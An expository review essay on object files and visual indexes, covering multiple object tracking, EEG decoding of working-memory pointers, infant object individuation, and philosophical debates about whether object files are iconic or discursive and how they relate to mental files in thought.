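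A search experiment by Jacquelyn Burkell and Pylyshyn, which Pylyshyn describes in the 2001 paper, supports the idea of direct access. Eleven Xs appeared, followed a second later by three to five more. All the Xs then turned into slanted red or green lines, and participants searched the later items for a target such as a green line slanting left. The speed of the search depended on what the other later items looked like, as if the original eleven were not there. Placing the later items further apart did not slow the search, although it should have if attention had to scan the space between them.

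A theory of indexes also has to allow for people choosing which objects to track. In one experiment from *Dynamics of target selection in Multiple Object Tracking (MOT)*, Pylyshyn and Annan (2006) flashed four of eight circles and asked participants to track either those four or the other four. When the flashing lasted 360 ms, participants tracked 92.5% of the flashed circles but 86.8% of the unflashed ones. When it lasted 1,080 ms, the figures were 93.6% and 93.0%. They suggest that flashed objects capture indexes automatically, whereas people have to move their attention to the unflashed objects one by one before indexes attach to them. The results fit this explanation, but a theory without indexes could also allow deliberate selection to take longer.

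### Indexes and object files

Pylyshyn regards his theory as close to the object-file theory of Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, but he names two differences. First, he was mainly concerned with what connects an object file to its object, which in his theory is an index. Second, the index follows the object without using the file's contents. Kahneman and colleagues had come close to the first point when they suggested that a FINST might be the initial phase of an object file, before it contains any features.

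Some tracking results support the second point. Brian Scholl and Pylyshyn found that people could keep tracking objects that disappeared gradually along an edge, as if behind a screen, and reappeared in the same way. They did much worse when the objects shrank to a point and grew back at the same places and times. Tracking seems to depend on whether the object disappears as a solid thing does when something blocks the view. In unpublished experiments that Pylyshyn mentions, people failed to notice when a tracked object changed colour or shape while it was out of sight.

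But the colour effects that Hollingworth and Franconeri found are a problem for the second point. If an object's earlier colour helps the visual system to match it after an interruption, then either the index uses stored features or something other than the index also helps to track the object. Standard tracking experiments can't show which is true, because their objects all look alike, so colour could not help even if the visual system normally used it.

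### What limits the number of targets?

The original theory explains the tracking limit by proposing that people have only four or five indexes, which matches the number of targets people can track in most experiments. It does not directly explain why the students in Pylyshyn and Storm's experiment became slower and less accurate with each added target. Pylyshyn and Storm suggested that people keep track of the targets in parallel but have to check the indexed objects one at a time when a square appears. They admitted that a parallel process with a limited resource would also explain the data.

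Later results favour a more flexible tracking limit than a fixed number of objects. Ayare and Srivastava cite a 2007 study in which George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri found that people could track eight objects with 94% accuracy if the objects moved slowly enough. The highest speed at which people could maintain that accuracy fell smoothly as the number of targets rose, with no sudden drop after four or five.

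*Exhausting attentional tracking resources with a single fast-moving object* (Holcombe and Chen, 2011) compared tracking one target with tracking two. Two discs circled the centre of the screen on an inner ring and two on an outer ring, and each pair sometimes reversed direction. Six observers followed either one disc or one disc on each ring. If people have at least four indexes, adding a second target should not reduce the speed at which they can follow the first. Adding one lowered the speed limit by 0.46 revolutions per second, from just under two. At high speeds, the observers did about as well as if they had followed one target and guessed about the other. For example, someone who was right 90% of the time with one target would be right about 70% of the time with two. Holcombe and Chen conclude that targets share a limited resource, and that a single target can use all of this resource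 if it moves fast enough.

On another account, the real limit on tracking is spacing. Targets interfere with each other and with nontargets when they come close, and faster objects do so more often in a given time. Franconeri and his colleagues tested this by varying speed while holding the distance travelled constant. Observers tracked six discs, each circling opposite an identical nontarget. Over 2.4 revolutions, accuracy was 71.5%, 74.5% and 71.7% at speeds of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 revolutions per second. Tripling the distance to 7.2 revolutions reduced accuracy to 58.4%. Accuracy also fell to 66% at the highest speed, 1.6 revolutions per second, which they attributed to a limit on following any single object, regardless of how many others there are.

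Holcombe and Chen's results are difficult to explain by spacing. Adding a second target lowered the speed limit as much when the outer ring was 9 degrees from the centre as when it was 4 degrees away. In their second experiment, they also kept the distance travelled constant and excluded trials with eye movements, and the limit still fell from 1.63 revolutions per second with one target to 1.14 with two. However, if targets share a resource, speed should impair tracking of six targets far more than tracking of two, yet Franconeri's observers did no worse at 1.2 revolutions per second than at 0.4. The displays differed too much for an exact comparison, but neither account easily explains both sets of results.

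The two halves of the visual field also seem to have partly separate supplies of the resource. In a third experiment, Holcombe and Chen found that adding a second target impaired tracking more when it was on the same side of the screen as the first than when it was on the opposite side. They kept the discs far enough apart to avoid ordinary interference between neighbours.

The resource might simply be time. If one focus of attention switches rapidly between targets, it samples each of two targets half as often as it would a single target. Ayare and Srivastava point to a later study by Holcombe and Chen in which the limit for two targets was almost half the limit for one, and the limit for three almost a third, as switching would predict. Holcombe and Chen had earlier, in 2011, leaned towards a parallel resource because experiments by Piers Howe, Michael Cohen and Todd Horowitz counted against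 serial switching.

People may also use different methods for different tasks. *Multiple-target tracking in human and machine vision* describes a proposal that people follow identical targets in parallel but distinct ones serially, because they have to keep each distinct target's features together with its location. *Exploring the effectiveness of auditory, visual, and audio-visual sensory cues* describes a model in which tracking looks more serial when telling the targets apart requires fine detail. A strictly fixed number of indexes now seems the least likely explanation of the limit, but a system could still use indexes if their number or precision varied with the task's demands.

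### Losing track of which target is which

An index is supposed to stay attached to one object, so a person who successfully tracks four targets should know at the end which is which. Pylyshyn reported in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004) that people are poor at this. Each target started with a label, such as a digit. The labels disappeared, the objects moved, and observers then had to pick out the targets and say which label each had started with. According to Ayare and Srivastava, after ten seconds observers picked out 70% of the targets but labelled only 30% correctly.

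One possible reason is that targets get swapped. If targets 1 and 3 pass close together and their indexes change places, the observer will still pick out both targets at the end but label both wrongly. A swap between a target and a nontarget counts as a tracking error instead. Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system suppresses nontargets, which would make swaps with nontargets rarer than swaps between targets. In support of this, he found in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking (MOT)* (2006) that people were worse at detecting small dots on nontargets than on targets or in the empty space between objects. Observers might also keep track of a target but forget its digit. It isn't possible to tell from the 30% figure alone how often each of these happens.

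Ayare and Srivastava take the gap as a reason to do without indexes. In their own experiments, people identified targets about as well as they tracked them when there were three or fewer, but less well when there were more. Their computational model has two maps. The first records where objects are and updates without effort. The second marks the places that the observer is attending to, and updating it takes effort. When a marked place no longer contains an object, the model moves the mark to a nearby place that does. With more targets, the model updates each mark less often, so marks end up on the wrong objects more often. The model contains nothing that distinguishes one mark from another, yet it reproduces both the decline in tracking with more targets and the gap between tracking and identification.

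They also question whether tracking works without encoded locations. In an experiment by Scholl and colleagues, all the objects vanished at the end of a trial and all but one returned 200 ms later. People were better at indicating where the missing object had been if it was a target, so they must have had access to the targets' locations. This challenges Pylyshyn's account but doesn't refute it, because he had already allowed that people may store target locations, perhaps to recover targets they lose, without using them for the tracking itself.

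These results weaken the case that tracking passes the test of a *separate token*. An observer could track successfully by keeping a set of targets, with no item that stands for any one of them, and so know which objects are targets without being able to tell the targets apart. The identification results make separate tokens plausible for up to about three objects and doubtful beyond that.

Tracking experiments provide little evidence of *shared storage*, since an index stores nothing and observers often failed to keep even one digit matched to the right object. The experiments also don't test *joint use in reasoning*, because observers never had to combine two facts about one target. They provide better evidence of *persistence through change*. People can follow moving targets for many seconds, even when the targets pass out of sight, though they may retain only the fact that an object is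 one of the targets.

If indexes exist, they easily pass the test of *reference by relation*. Suppose again that the indexes on targets 1 and 3 have changed places. On Pylyshyn's theory, an index refers to whatever it is attached to, so the digit 3 is now false information about the cross that began as number 1, like the false hometown on the teacher's card. If Ayare and Srivastava are right, the visual system finds each target by looking near a stored location. That alone would not make the reference descriptive, since a stored location, like the student's hair colour, may serve only as evidence. But their model records only that something at that place is a target. It keeps no link to a particular cross, so a mark that is now on another cross is not a mistake about the first.

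## Brain signals that count items regardless of their features

Tracking experiments leave it unclear whether people have a separate pointer on each target, so researchers have also looked for pointers in brain activity. They have mostly done this while people use *working memory*, which keeps a few items available for some seconds. If working memory has pointers separate from the features they lead to, some brain activity should depend on how many items a person holds, regardless of whether the items are colours, orientations or sounds.

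Researchers usually measure these signals with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. While people remember items from one side of a screen, the voltage over the opposite side of the brain becomes more negative. This *contralateral delay activity* grows with each added item and levels off at about three or four. Roy and Faubert (2022), in *Is the Contralateral Delay Activity (CDA) a robust neural correlate*, used one automatic procedure to extract it from the raw data of eight studies, although six of the studies shared two co-authors, Edward Awh and Edward Vogel.

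But a person who holds more items usually holds more features too. The psychologist Paul Bays showed in 2018 that the neurons storing the features could produce the same curve on their own if their activity levelled off as items were added. A signal that grows with the number of items is therefore not enough to show that pointers exist.

### Training a decoder on colours and testing it on orientations

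Thyer, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Storage in Visual Working Memory Recruits a Content-Independent Pointer System*, looked for a pattern that stays the same when the features change. On each trial, participants saw five shapes for a quarter of a second and remembered one to four of them over a one-second blank delay. The other shapes were placeholders that kept the display about equally full and bright. After the delay, participants reported whether one of the shapes had changed.

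In the first experiment, 33 people remembered the colours of squares. In the second, 31 people remembered the orientations of discs with a bar cut out of them. Some discs were orange and some green, and people learned before each block which colour mattered. A display with one orange disc and four green ones was therefore a one-item trial in some blocks and a four-item trial in others. In the third experiment, 20 people remembered both the colour and the orientation of each disc.

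To train the decoder, Thyer and colleagues put trials with the same number of items into groups of twenty and averaged the voltage at each of 30 electrodes over 50 milliseconds (ms). The decoder is a simple probe that multiplies each voltage v by a weight w and adds up the results:

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₃₀v₃₀

Three cut-off points divide the possible values of s into four ranges, one for each number of items. Training adjusts the weights and cut-offs until s usually falls in the right range. Thyer and colleagues trained the decoder on 80% of a person's data and tested it on the rest. During the delay, it was right 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

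They then applied the weights learned from a person's colour trials, unchanged, to the same person's orientation trials. Among the 24 people who did both experiments, the decoder was right 33% of the time, and 34% when it was trained on orientation and tested on colour. The drop from about 42% could mean that part of the original pattern was specific to colour or orientation. It could also come from small differences in electrode placement, since each experiment took place on a separate visit.

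The third experiment separates items from features more directly. A disc remembered for both its colour and its orientation is one item with two features. A decoder trained on single features to distinguish one item from two classified this disc as one item 65% of the time, the same rate as for a single item with one feature. It classified two items with one feature each as one item only 35% of the time. If the decoder's output had depended on the number of features, it would have classified the disc as one item about as rarely as it did the pair.

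Henry Jones and colleagues reported in 2024 that the pattern also carries over between visual features that different parts of the cortex process, including colour and motion. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) describes a pattern shared by colours and words, even when people saw coloured words and remembered only the word or only the colour. Yu and Lau's *Features fade, pointers persist* used magnetic recordings and found that activity in one part of the parietal lobe varied with the number of objects throughout the delay, while activity in a neighbouring part varied with the number of features only while people were forming the memory.

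### Sounds, and the diamonds that came with them

Suplica, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence for modality-independent storage in working memory*, tested whether the pattern extends beyond vision. In their first experiment, they analysed data from 24 people, who saw two diamonds one after the other, each with an everyday sound. Participants remembered the colours, the sounds or both, depending on the block. On one-item trials, a grey diamond with white noise replaced one of the pairs.

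A decoder trained to tell one colour from two could also tell one sound from two, and one trained on sounds also worked for colours. Accuracy was not reliably lower in the untrained sense, but the statistics were too weak to show that it was equal. A colour and a sound remembered together as a pair again counted as one item. The EEG also clearly differed between blocks in which people remembered colours and those in which they remembered sounds, so they had not simply stored both every time.

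If items introduced without vision use up the same pointers as visible ones, the mechanism that supports visual object files may also support files on things a person has only heard about. Suplica and colleagues' results suggest this, but every sound was accompanied by a coloured diamond. A participant could have remembered a sound by putting a visual index on the diamond and attaching the sound to it. The difference between the colour and sound blocks doesn't rule this out, because an index would contain no colour. A stricter experiment would play the sounds with nothing on the screen.

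Senses that share a signal may also have separate supplies of pointers. Suplica and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people remembered more when some items were visual and others auditory, as if each sense had its own store. In *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations*, Chopurian, Weber and Christophel (2026) had 81 people remember two items, each an orientation or a pitch, for 13.8 seconds. Recall was worse when more of the items were visual, although the total was always two.

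Suplica and colleagues suggest that similar items may interfere with each other after storage, when people decide on an answer. Another possibility is that all the senses share one set of pointers but store features separately. *Contextual Pointers and Sensory Codes in Working Memory* proposes this kind of division, in which the number of pointers limits how many items people can hold and a separate system limits how precisely they remember each one. Remembering two orientations could then make the memory of each less precise, even if pointers were still available.

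### Awh and Vogel's case for pointers

Working memory is usually defined as holding an item by sustaining the brain activity specific to its features. Awh and Vogel (2025), in *Working memory needs pointers*, argue that this definition leaves out the need to recognise particular instances and connect each with its context. *The Role of Location-Context Binding in Nonspatial Visual Working Memory* illustrates this need with a red, a black and a blue car that drive through an intersection. Someone is then told to follow the first one. Remembering the three colours vividly does not help unless the person also remembers which car came first. If two of the cars were the same red, the person could not even tell from the colours how many cars there had been.

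Awh and Vogel propose that a pointer ties each item to its place and time, while other activity maintains its features. They attribute the signals that track the number of items to these pointers. Suplica and colleagues add the hypothesis that assigning a pointer is the first step in forming a lasting memory of an event.

A pointer that tracks objects by place and time should be able to follow an object with no lasting features. Jones, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Electroencephalogram decoding of the attentional selection and tracking of featureless objects*, created such objects from a dense grid of crosses. One cross switched to a new random orientation, then a nearby cross did, and so on, so viewers saw something move across the grid. The object was not present in any still frame, and no part of its appearance stayed the same.

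Participants tracked one or two of these objects and, after a short delay, chose between an object's true final position and one close to it. A decoder could distinguish tracking one object from tracking two, and when trained on one phase of the trial, it also worked on the others. This fits Awh and Vogel's theory, but tracking a second object also meant attending to a second location. Jones and colleagues had also not yet compared the signal directly with the one from working memory.

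### Attention, effort and a continuous resource

Spatial attention could plausibly explain all these signals instead, because people who remember more items usually attend to more places. Thyer and colleagues addressed this possibility with data from an earlier experiment in which people remembered the orientations of two or four notched discs. In some displays of four, the notches lined up so that each pair of discs seemed to form a rectangle. This grouping did not change the area the discs covered or a brain rhythm that varies with the number of attended places. The decoder at first classified the four grouped discs like four separate ones, but by about 850 ms after they appeared, it could no longer reliably distinguish them from two discs.

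In a second experiment, Suplica and colleagues varied the number of items and the number of places independently. Sixteen people remembered one or three items, presented either all in one place or in three places. The researchers compared brain activity between every pair of conditions to see what made it similar. The number of items, the number of places and the sense involved each explained part of the pattern that the others could not, so attention to places is unlikely to account for the whole signal.

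The older delay signal is harder to separate from attention. In *Contralateral delay activity during dynamic spatial updates in working memory*, Chernik, van den Berg and Lundqvist (2026) found that the signal switched sides of the brain when a remembered object moved to the other side of the visual field. Results from a visually identical task with nothing to remember suggested that attention explained only part of this switch.

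Holding more items also takes more effort, and pupils tend to widen with effort, so Suplica and colleagues added pupil size to their analysis. Pupil size never explained anything that the other factors did not. In the first experiment, however, including it reduced the time points with a reliable effect of item count from 51 to 18 out of 58, though the effect remained reliable on average over the delay. In the main analysis of the second experiment, including it made no difference. Effort probably does not produce the signal, but the first experiment alone would not have ruled that out.

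In a third rival account, working memory has no fixed number of places. It divides a continuous resource among the items it stores, so each memory becomes less precise as more are added. The decoder results are evidence against the version of this account in which only feature-storing neurons produce the load signal, because a decoder that relied on colour-specific activity should fail on orientations. But the results do not show that the number of pointers is fixed. Thyer and colleagues never asked anyone to remember more than four items, and a resource could be continuous even if the brain also registered how many items shared it.

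The signal might also come from a process unrelated to pointers. *Working Memory and Attention* points out that measures of load do not show what a person remembers, so they could reflect control processes that help maintain the items. Suplica and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to see at a glance how many things there are could also produce such a signal.

### Splitting an object in two

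The psychologists Halely Balaban and Roy Luria study pointers by trying to break them. *Visual working memory's pointer system* (2025) defines a pointer as the connection between a memory and an object in view, which allows the memory to change when the object does. If something breaks the connection, the brain can no longer access the memory and has to discard it and build a new one, a process they call *resetting*.

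Balaban, Trafton Drew and Luria tested the idea in 2019 in three experiments with 16 people each. Objects moved across the screen for 400 ms and then either kept moving whole or split into halves that went separate ways. The delay activity dropped sharply about 200 ms after the split and only then rose, whereas it should have risen steadily if people simply updated their memory from one object to two. Roy and Faubert saw the effect in their own analysis of the raw data.

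The drop also occurred when people had to remember only the colour, which both halves kept, so losing track of the relevant feature can't explain it. When a thin frame surrounded each half from the start, the drop disappeared, although the halves moved as before. Balaban and Luria conclude that pointers attach to objects, and that the frames had led people to see two objects all along.

People's answers show a similar interruption in related experiments, where they watched moving shapes and reported any change of shape. They rarely missed a change unless it happened just as the shape split, and 250 ms later they were nearly perfect again. They also noticed changes in a second object that stayed whole, even at the moment the first one split, so the split had not simply distracted them.

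A split also creates a sudden change of direction, which might confuse a pointer that follows paths. Balaban (2026), in *Working memory's pointer system is governed by physical objecthood, not spatiotemporal information*, separated the effects of splitting and turning. When a whole shape made a right-angled turn, 15 participants noticed changes as well as usual. When only half the shape turned, 30 other participants missed more changes at that moment, even in the half that continued straight on, and they missed still more in the half that turned. Splitting also caused a smaller increase in missed changes when the halves had different colours from the start, so part of the effect is ordinary difficulty in watching a shape split.

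These studies also raise a problem for Awh and Vogel. In a 2023 experiment that Balaban and Luria describe, two differently coloured shapes met, moved together and separated again. The delay activity fell after they met, as if memory held one unit. When they separated, the activity rose smoothly if the shapes had kept their colours, but the resetting drop came first if both had turned black on meeting. Balaban and Luria infer that the coloured shapes had kept two pointers while memory stored them as one unit.

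If they are right, the delay activity reflects the number of units in memory, and a unit can have more than one pointer. The same could be true of Thyer and colleagues' decoder, which treated four grouped discs as two. The inference assumes that the drop is a sign of a broken pointer. Balaban and Luria support this by reporting a drop when one object replaced another but not when a second object joined the first. There was also a drop when an object vanished behind a screen, unless viewers had seen a hole there for it to fall into.

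### From counting items to keeping files

The decoders extract only the number of items. A brain that kept a running total, like the shop inventory with a number beside "blue mug", could give the same readings, so the load signals alone are not evidence of a *separate token* for each item. The splitting experiments are better evidence, because people lost access to one object while keeping access to the one beside it. In a language model, researchers can test for separate tokens more directly by swapping binding IDs, the tags that link entities to attributes.

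Identical items would be a good test because only separate tokens could distinguish them. In *All identical objects reduce memory load at the late maintenance stage*, Guo, Park and colleagues (2025) found that memory load fell late in the delay when all the objects were the same. People may have started with a token for each object and ended with something closer to the inventory.

The evidence for *shared storage* is suggestive. With four items to remember, Thyer and colleagues' participants were right 76% of the time when each item had one relevant feature and 72% when it had two, so storing twice as many features lowered their accuracy only slightly. But only one feature could change on any trial, so people could have done as well with separate records of colours and orientations, each arranged by location.

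Pointers show *persistence through change* over the second or two that these experiments last. A pointer's connection to its object survives a sharp turn and a blank interval of about a second, but breaks when one object becomes two. It can also break when an object abruptly changes colour in full view, which is consistent with evidence that colour helps determine whether an object file continues.

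The colour version of the splitting experiment bears on *reference by relation*. Both halves still matched the stored colour, so a memory that found its object by that description could have continued with either half. The memory reset instead, which suggests that it depended on a connection to one particular object. It is less clear whether Awh and Vogel's pointers refer by relation, because a link to context might work like the description "the first car", which picks out whichever car came first.

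None of the experiments tests *joint use in reasoning*, because participants only had to detect a change in a single feature. The cars at the intersection could provide a test, because a person asked whether the first car was red has to combine the cars' order of arrival with their colours.

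## Whether object files are the same kind of thing as the files used in thought

In 1993, François Recanati used Treisman's object files to explain how people can think about something they see before they know what it is. As Murez and Recanati recount, he treated the onlookers' representation of Superman as a mental file in Perry's sense. On his account, the file refers to Superman because the onlookers are tracking him, whatever entries the file contains.

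Pylyshyn reached a similar view from the study of vision. He argued that if people could pick things out only by description, every concept in a description would depend on further concepts, and none would connect with the world. So some representations must refer to things directly, as the word "that" does. Philosophers had already made much the same argument about language, which encouraged the idea that vision and thought refer in the same way.

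Murez and Recanati draw a weaker conclusion, that object files are *precursors* of the files in thought. Files in thought are constituents of thoughts, so rules of rationality such as Frege's constraint apply to them. They also represent their objects *as* something. Pylyshyn held that an index cannot misrepresent its object, because it does not represent the object as anything. But Kaplan's man, who sees his own burning pants in a mirror, misrepresents himself as somebody else. According to Murez and Recanati, Pylyshyn conflates the question of whether a description fixes what a representation refers to with the question of whether it belongs to thought. Thinking "that man" involves a concept even though no description determines whom the thought is about.

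A precursor can differ greatly from what develops out of it. A file used in thought might get its information from an object file and still work on different principles.

### Two objects behind one screen

The claim that object files are closely connected to the files used in thought rests partly on experiments with infants. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, started from the fact that people follow things as members of kinds. A car in a crusher traces one continuous path, but at some point the car no longer exists and only a lump of metal and plastic remains. A person has to know something about cars to follow one as a car. Xu and Carey proposed that infants begin with the general concept of a bounded physical object, which they can follow by position and path alone, and learn about particular kinds later.

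Their first experiment adapted one that Elizabeth Spelke and Roberta Kestenbaum had done with four-month-olds. Twelve ten-month-olds watched two screens with a gap between them. A toy came out from the far side of the left screen and went back, and then an identical toy did the same on the right. Nothing crossed the gap. The experimenter then removed the screens to reveal either one toy or two. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, and these infants looked longer at one toy. Another twelve, who had seen a single toy travel across the gap, looked longer at two, though perhaps only because the second toy was new to them.

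The second experiment used a single wide screen and toys of different kinds. A duck came out on one side and went back, and then a ball came out on the other. An adult would conclude that there were at least two toys. Each group had 16 infants, again about ten months old.

| What the infants saw before the outcome | Looking at one object | Looking at two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Two screens, identical toys, nothing crossing the gap | 9.3 s | 7.5 s |
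| One screen, different toys coming out in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| One screen, no toys coming out | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |

The last row shows that infants preferred looking at two toys anyway. Seeing a duck and then a ball did not reduce this preference, and 15 of the 16 infants looked longer at two. Another group saw both toys together for about three seconds before they came out one at a time, and these infants overcame the preference. By 12 months, infants succeeded without having seen the toys together.

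Ten-month-olds who saw the duck and the ball in turn had looking times like those of infants who had seen neither, so they gave no sign of expecting either one toy or two behind the screen. This result doesn't support Murez and Recanati's stronger claim that infants in such experiments expect one object, much as adults see a single object in the tunnel effect.

Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, found a similar change between 10 and 12 months by measuring how infants searched with their hands. But even at 12 months, a difference in appearance is not always enough for infants to infer that there are two objects. Lin and colleagues (2024) describe failures with pairs of balls that differ only in size or colour. Infants can notice such differences, since they react when a tall object goes behind a large screen and a short one comes out. This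 suggests that the older infants in Xu and Carey's study succeeded because a duck and a ball are different kinds of thing.

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suspected that the task was too hard because removing the screen begins a new event, which the infant has to compare with the earlier one. This may be harder than following a single event. The objection is reasonable, but the infants who had seen both toys together faced the same comparison and succeeded.

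Carey and Xu (2001), in *Infants' knowledge of objects*, concluded that young infants' object representations and adults' object files are the same *natural kind*. A natural kind is a category, such as gold, whose members share an underlying nature, so discoveries about some hold for the rest. Infants and adults both give position and path priority over appearance. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues (2002) list several other researchers who equated infants' object representations with object files.

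Two separate mechanisms could be similar in this way, because position and path are good guides to almost any solid object. It is also unclear whether the two systems track the same things. On one popular view, object files are tuned to three-dimensional bodies that hold together and have boundaries. In *What do object files pick out?*, Green (2018) argues that they select anything the visual system groups together by its ordinary principles of organisation. If he is right about adults, experimenters could test Carey and Xu's claim by checking whether infants also track visual groups that are not solid bodies.

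### Sentences or pictures

Even if infants and adults have the same object files, those files might encode information differently from thought. A picture of a dog has parts that depict the dog's ears and nose, but no part of the word "dog" stands for an ear. Philosophers call a representation *iconic* if it works like the picture and *discursive* if it consists of separate symbols, as a sentence does. If object files are discursive, thought could use their contents with little change.

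*What Is an Object File?* (Green and Quilty-Dunn, 2021) defends a discursive view, on which a file has separate slots for different categories of feature, such as colour and shape. Its main evidence is that the preview benefit survives a change from "bread" to "BREAD", even though an image of lowercase letters would not match capitals, and a change from a word to a picture of what it names. The benefit also carries over to sounds. Kerry Jordan, Kait Clark and Stephen Mitroff showed people pictures in two boxes, such as a telephone and a hammer, then moved the boxes and played a sound. People were faster to recognise that a ringing sound matched one of the pictures when the ringing came from the side where the telephone's box had ended up.

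Green and Quilty-Dunn also point out that people can track an object while its colour, shape and size change. This suggests that the part of the file that refers to the object is separate from the parts that describe it, as "that" is separate from "is red" in the sentence "That is red".

Caulfield and colleagues looked for a similar division among the features themselves. People found an item that stood out, then judged its features from memory. Their memory was less precise for the feature that had made the item stand out than for another of its features. In related experiments, people saw a red tilted bar among green tilted bars and preferred the description "That red bar is tilted" to "That tilted bar is red". Caulfield and colleagues suggest that people use the distinctive feature to pick out the object and give priority to the other feature in working memory.

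This resembles the division of a sentence into subject and predicate, but there are other explanations. A person can find the odd one out by noticing that its colour differs, without noticing the exact shade. A speaker who wants to be understood will put the distinguishing feature next to "that", whatever format vision uses. The results would be stronger evidence if the difference in precision remained when people had to attend equally closely to both features.

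The features that help to pick out an object may also vary. In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green reject three simpler models, in which all features, no features, or a fixed subset of features guide reference. Their alternative, in which the guiding features can vary, fits the mixed evidence about colour and object correspondence better than Pylyshyn's theory, in which no encoded feature guides reference.

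### Block's case against the term

In *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block argues that the term covers two fundamentally different things, iconic representations in perception and conceptual representations in working memory that contain remnants of perception. He accepts that some so-called object files are partly discursive, but denies that those in perception are.

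To argue that object files are iconic, Block cites displays in which tilted bars alternate rapidly with bars at a different angle. Viewers see the bars rotate through the angles in between. If the experimenter changes the depth cues so that the bars no longer look like separate objects, viewers see no rotation. Block infers that vision represents objects in a medium that can vary smoothly, as a picture can. Green replies that any theory would have to predict the motion people see. As Block acknowledges, discursive object files could also work together with iconic representations of space, so this evidence favours his view but does not settle the matter.

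Block's argument about the preview benefit is more effective. In the experiments with words and sounds, at least a second passes between the preview and the target, and the benefit can last eight seconds. The detailed visual memory that follows a glance lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. A longer-lasting form, which Block calls fragile memory, lasts up to four or five seconds, but new images easily overwrite it. The preview benefit therefore probably depends on working memory and is poor evidence about the format of perception.

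Working memory differs from perception in other ways. After a brief flash of twelve letters, people can report only three or four. But if a tone right after the flash indicates which row to report, they can report three or four letters from any row, so they must have briefly retained nearly all twelve. A patterned disc also looks fainter when a similar pattern surrounds it, but not when people see one of the two and hold the other in memory.

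Working memory can change what it stores to suit the task. Yuna Kwak and Clayton Curtis asked people to remember either the tilt of a striped pattern or the direction of a cloud of moving dots. When they converted the brain activity during the delay into an image, it showed a single tilted stripe in both tasks, although the dots contained no stripe.

Block thinks this casts doubt on whether perceptual object files can ground singular thought, but the argument is weaker than the one about format. The teacher's card would still be about the same student if it gave the wrong hometown. Similarly, if working memory turns a cloud of dots into a stripe, the stripe may still stand for that cloud. To show that a memory has lost its connection to its object, an experiment would have to make people confuse one remembered object with another, not just remember an object in a simplified form.

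In *Perceptual Pluralism*, Quilty-Dunn argues that perception uses several formats, and he defends the claim that some are discursive with evidence from eye movements. Each time the eyes jump, the visual system has to work out which objects are the same as before, yet people retain only three or four letters across the jump. If the visual system relied on a detailed picture, they should retain more. Block answers that the picture largely disappears during the jump and that working memory carries over what remains. They disagree partly about whether vision must match objects across eye movements on its own.

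Experiments could help answer this question. One could show more boxes than working memory can hold and test whether the word "apple" speeds the naming of a picture of an apple in the same box 200 milliseconds later. If it did, perception itself would seem to contain abstract information. Another experiment could use magnetic stimulation. Block cites work by Ilja Sligte and colleagues in which magnetic pulses over a visual area impaired fragile memory, while pulses over the prefrontal cortex impaired working memory. An experimenter could apply the same pulses during the preview task and see which ones reduce the preview benefit.

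### Mistakes without descriptions

Santiago Echeverri also thinks that object files are iconic, but for a different reason. In *Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (2017), he asks the reader to cut two identical lemons in half and press a half of one against a half of the other. Someone who sees a single lemon has mistakenly joined parts that do not belong together. This is different from attributing a wrong property to an object, because the viewer has not yet singled out an object correctly.

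On Pylyshyn's theory, an index has no content that could be wrong in this way. Echeverri proposes that an object file is a picture-like representation of an object's parts, because a picture can be inaccurate without containing a predicate. Tracking errors have the same explanation. When a target passes close to a nontarget, the visual system may join the beginning of one path to the end of the other, as if they belonged to one object.

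Echeverri's theory explains these mistakes better than Pylyshyn's does. It also narrows the gap that Murez and Recanati saw between vision and thought, because on his theory object files can already misrepresent. But it does not explain how the word "apple" helps people name a picture. Echeverri leaves such knowledge to what he calls recognitional files. An astronaut on an unknown planet could open an object file on a strange thing without recognising it, and a recognitional file would become active only if she recognised it. Echeverri may therefore be right about one stage of processing and Green and Quilty-Dunn about another, which would make Block's complaint about the term more reasonable.

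### Files on people

In *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought*, Murez, Joulia Smortchkova and Brent Strickland (2020) examine the ambitious claim that one psychological kind underlies all and only singular thoughts. They conclude that the available data do not support it. As Goodman explains their objection, file theorists often assume that all files in thought share the characteristic properties of object files, but nobody has adequately shown this. Even if every object file refers to a particular thing without a description, some files in thought may not.

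Object files differ considerably from the files used in thought. In vision, people usually track about four objects, mostly by where they are and how they move. Keeping track of a person can take much more, as an example by the philosopher Ruth Millikan shows. You watch Kate at a party, glance away and find her again, and then hear her voice from another room. A day later you recognise her, and in time you learn things about her from friends. But you might not have recognised her in Singapore, where you had no reason to expect her. No single perceptual connection links all this information.

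How long the files last is a less clear difference. Block describes experiments in which people remembered objects from natural scenes for up to 30 minutes. The results led the experimenters, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson, to speak of object files in long-term memory. Someone who thinks the two are the same kind of thing could also say that people have many files but can use only a few at once. This would be more convincing if people found it harder to think about several absent friends while tracking three discs. Even then, the two tasks might use different kinds of file and share only a limit on attention.

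People and objects also persist under different conditions. As Xu and Carey point out, a man ceases to exist when he dies, but his body does not. An object file could keep tracking the body, while a file on the man has to reflect his death. *Singular Thought* (Murez and Smortchkova 2014) accordingly discusses person files alongside object files. A SELF file is presumably closer to a person file, since a thinker takes herself to be a person and not just a body on a continuous path.

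### How seriously to take the analogy

Philosophers disagree about what a mental file is, which makes it harder to say whether object files and mental files are the same kind of thing. One problem comes from treating a file as a container. If believing that Holloway lived nearby consists in having the entry "lived nearby" in a file on Holloway, then the belief depends on what the file contains. But the file is also supposed to be the concept of Holloway, which is part of that belief, so each seems to contain the other. It is also unclear which file should hold the belief that Holloway lived near Bach, since it concerns both men.

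In *Mental Filing*, Goodman and Gray add a problem about when one file ends and another begins. A birdwatcher sees that a bird has a yellow bill and then that it has a graduated tail, and infers that it is a yellow-billed cuckoo. On Recanati's original theory, one continuing perceptual relation keeps both pieces of information in one file. A week later she recognises the bird, sees that it is healthy, and infers that some yellow-billed cuckoo is healthy. This inference is as direct as the first, although it draws on two different relations to the bird.

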